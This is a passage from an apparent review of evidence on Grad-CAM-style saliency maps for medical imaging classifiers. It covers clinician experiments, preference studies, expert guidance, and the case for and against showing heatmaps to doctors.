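Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each clinician saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see these predictions with or without Grad-CAM-style heatmaps.

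The accurate model's predictions improved the clinicians' diagnoses, and the biased model's predictions made them considerably worse. Adding heatmaps to the biased predictions did not significantly reduce the harm, even though some of the maps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis. This experiment is stronger evidence about clinical use than any overlap score because it measured the clinicians' diagnoses. However, it used written cases, and doctors who work with the same system every day might learn to recognize its errors.

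Arun and colleagues also cite a study of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in which clinicians did no better with saliency maps and the model's prediction than with the prediction alone. That study made its maps with Integrated Gradients, so it is not direct evidence about Grad-CAM.

Asking clinicians which explanations they like is easier, but it only measures their preferences. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the techniques they rated, and the maps came second to last in a separate ranking. One surgeon complained that the map showed where the system was looking but not whether it was confident. Printing each label's probability beside its map would address that complaint, but not the surgeons' other objection, that the maps emphasized obvious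 structures over the dangerous areas next to them.

Clinicians' approval of a saliency map is also a poor measure of its quality. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps depend largely on edges in the image. Clinicians can judge whether a map is clear and medically plausible, but they cannot see whether the network used the highlighted area.

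### Guidance and the decision to show maps

Professional guidance does not require heatmaps for the use of a classifier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, describes a consensus of 37 experts convened by ESMO, the European Society for Medical Oncology. The experts considered accurate reference labels, performance and generalizability essential for AI-based biomarkers, and they recommended explainability but did not require it.

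The reasoning is that clinical trials can justify using a reproducible tool even if nobody can explain each prediction. The consensus is about cancer biomarkers, but the same argument applies to X-rays. Unlike a plausible heatmap, a trial can show that a pneumothorax detector helps patients.

Innani and colleagues expect explanations to contribute to trust, especially early in a tool's adoption, in high-stakes decisions and during regulatory review, though they do not consider them strictly necessary in every case. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanation methods often give false hope when doctors use them to decide about an individual patient.

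In their review, Innani and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse, and consider both necessary for clinical trust. A map has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps an expert form a clinically meaningful understanding. Comparisons with radiologists' outlines provide some evidence about causability but almost none about causal validity, which requires tests that alter the image, such as deleting the highlighted region or replacing a drain.

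Regulators can also use information about the whole system. Innani and colleagues link transparency to frameworks such as the EU AI Act and US Food and Drug Administration guidance, and list what developers should document, including performance in subgroups and known failures. For a pneumothorax classifier, a table of results for patients with and without chest drains would be more useful to a regulator than a selection of heatmaps.

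The case for showing maps to clinicians is that they take little computing time, add information that a probability alone lacks, and can sometimes reveal an obvious error. For example, a doctor who sees that a "pneumonia" map peaks on a marker may decide to ignore the prediction.

The case against showing doctors these maps is that they naturally read a bright area as the location of the disease, and for small or irregular findings it often isn't. A well-placed map can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive, and the experiment with biased predictions gives little reason to expect doctors to reliably notice badly placed maps. For routine diagnosis, the case against showing the maps is stronger than the case for it on present evidence. If doctors need a location, a detection model trained on outlines is the better choice.

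Developers can make better use of the maps, because they can inspect many of them and test their suspicions by editing images or dividing the data into subgroups. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, examined a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for correct detections and false alarms. The researchers called this step primarily exploratory because they had no marked locations to compare the maps with.
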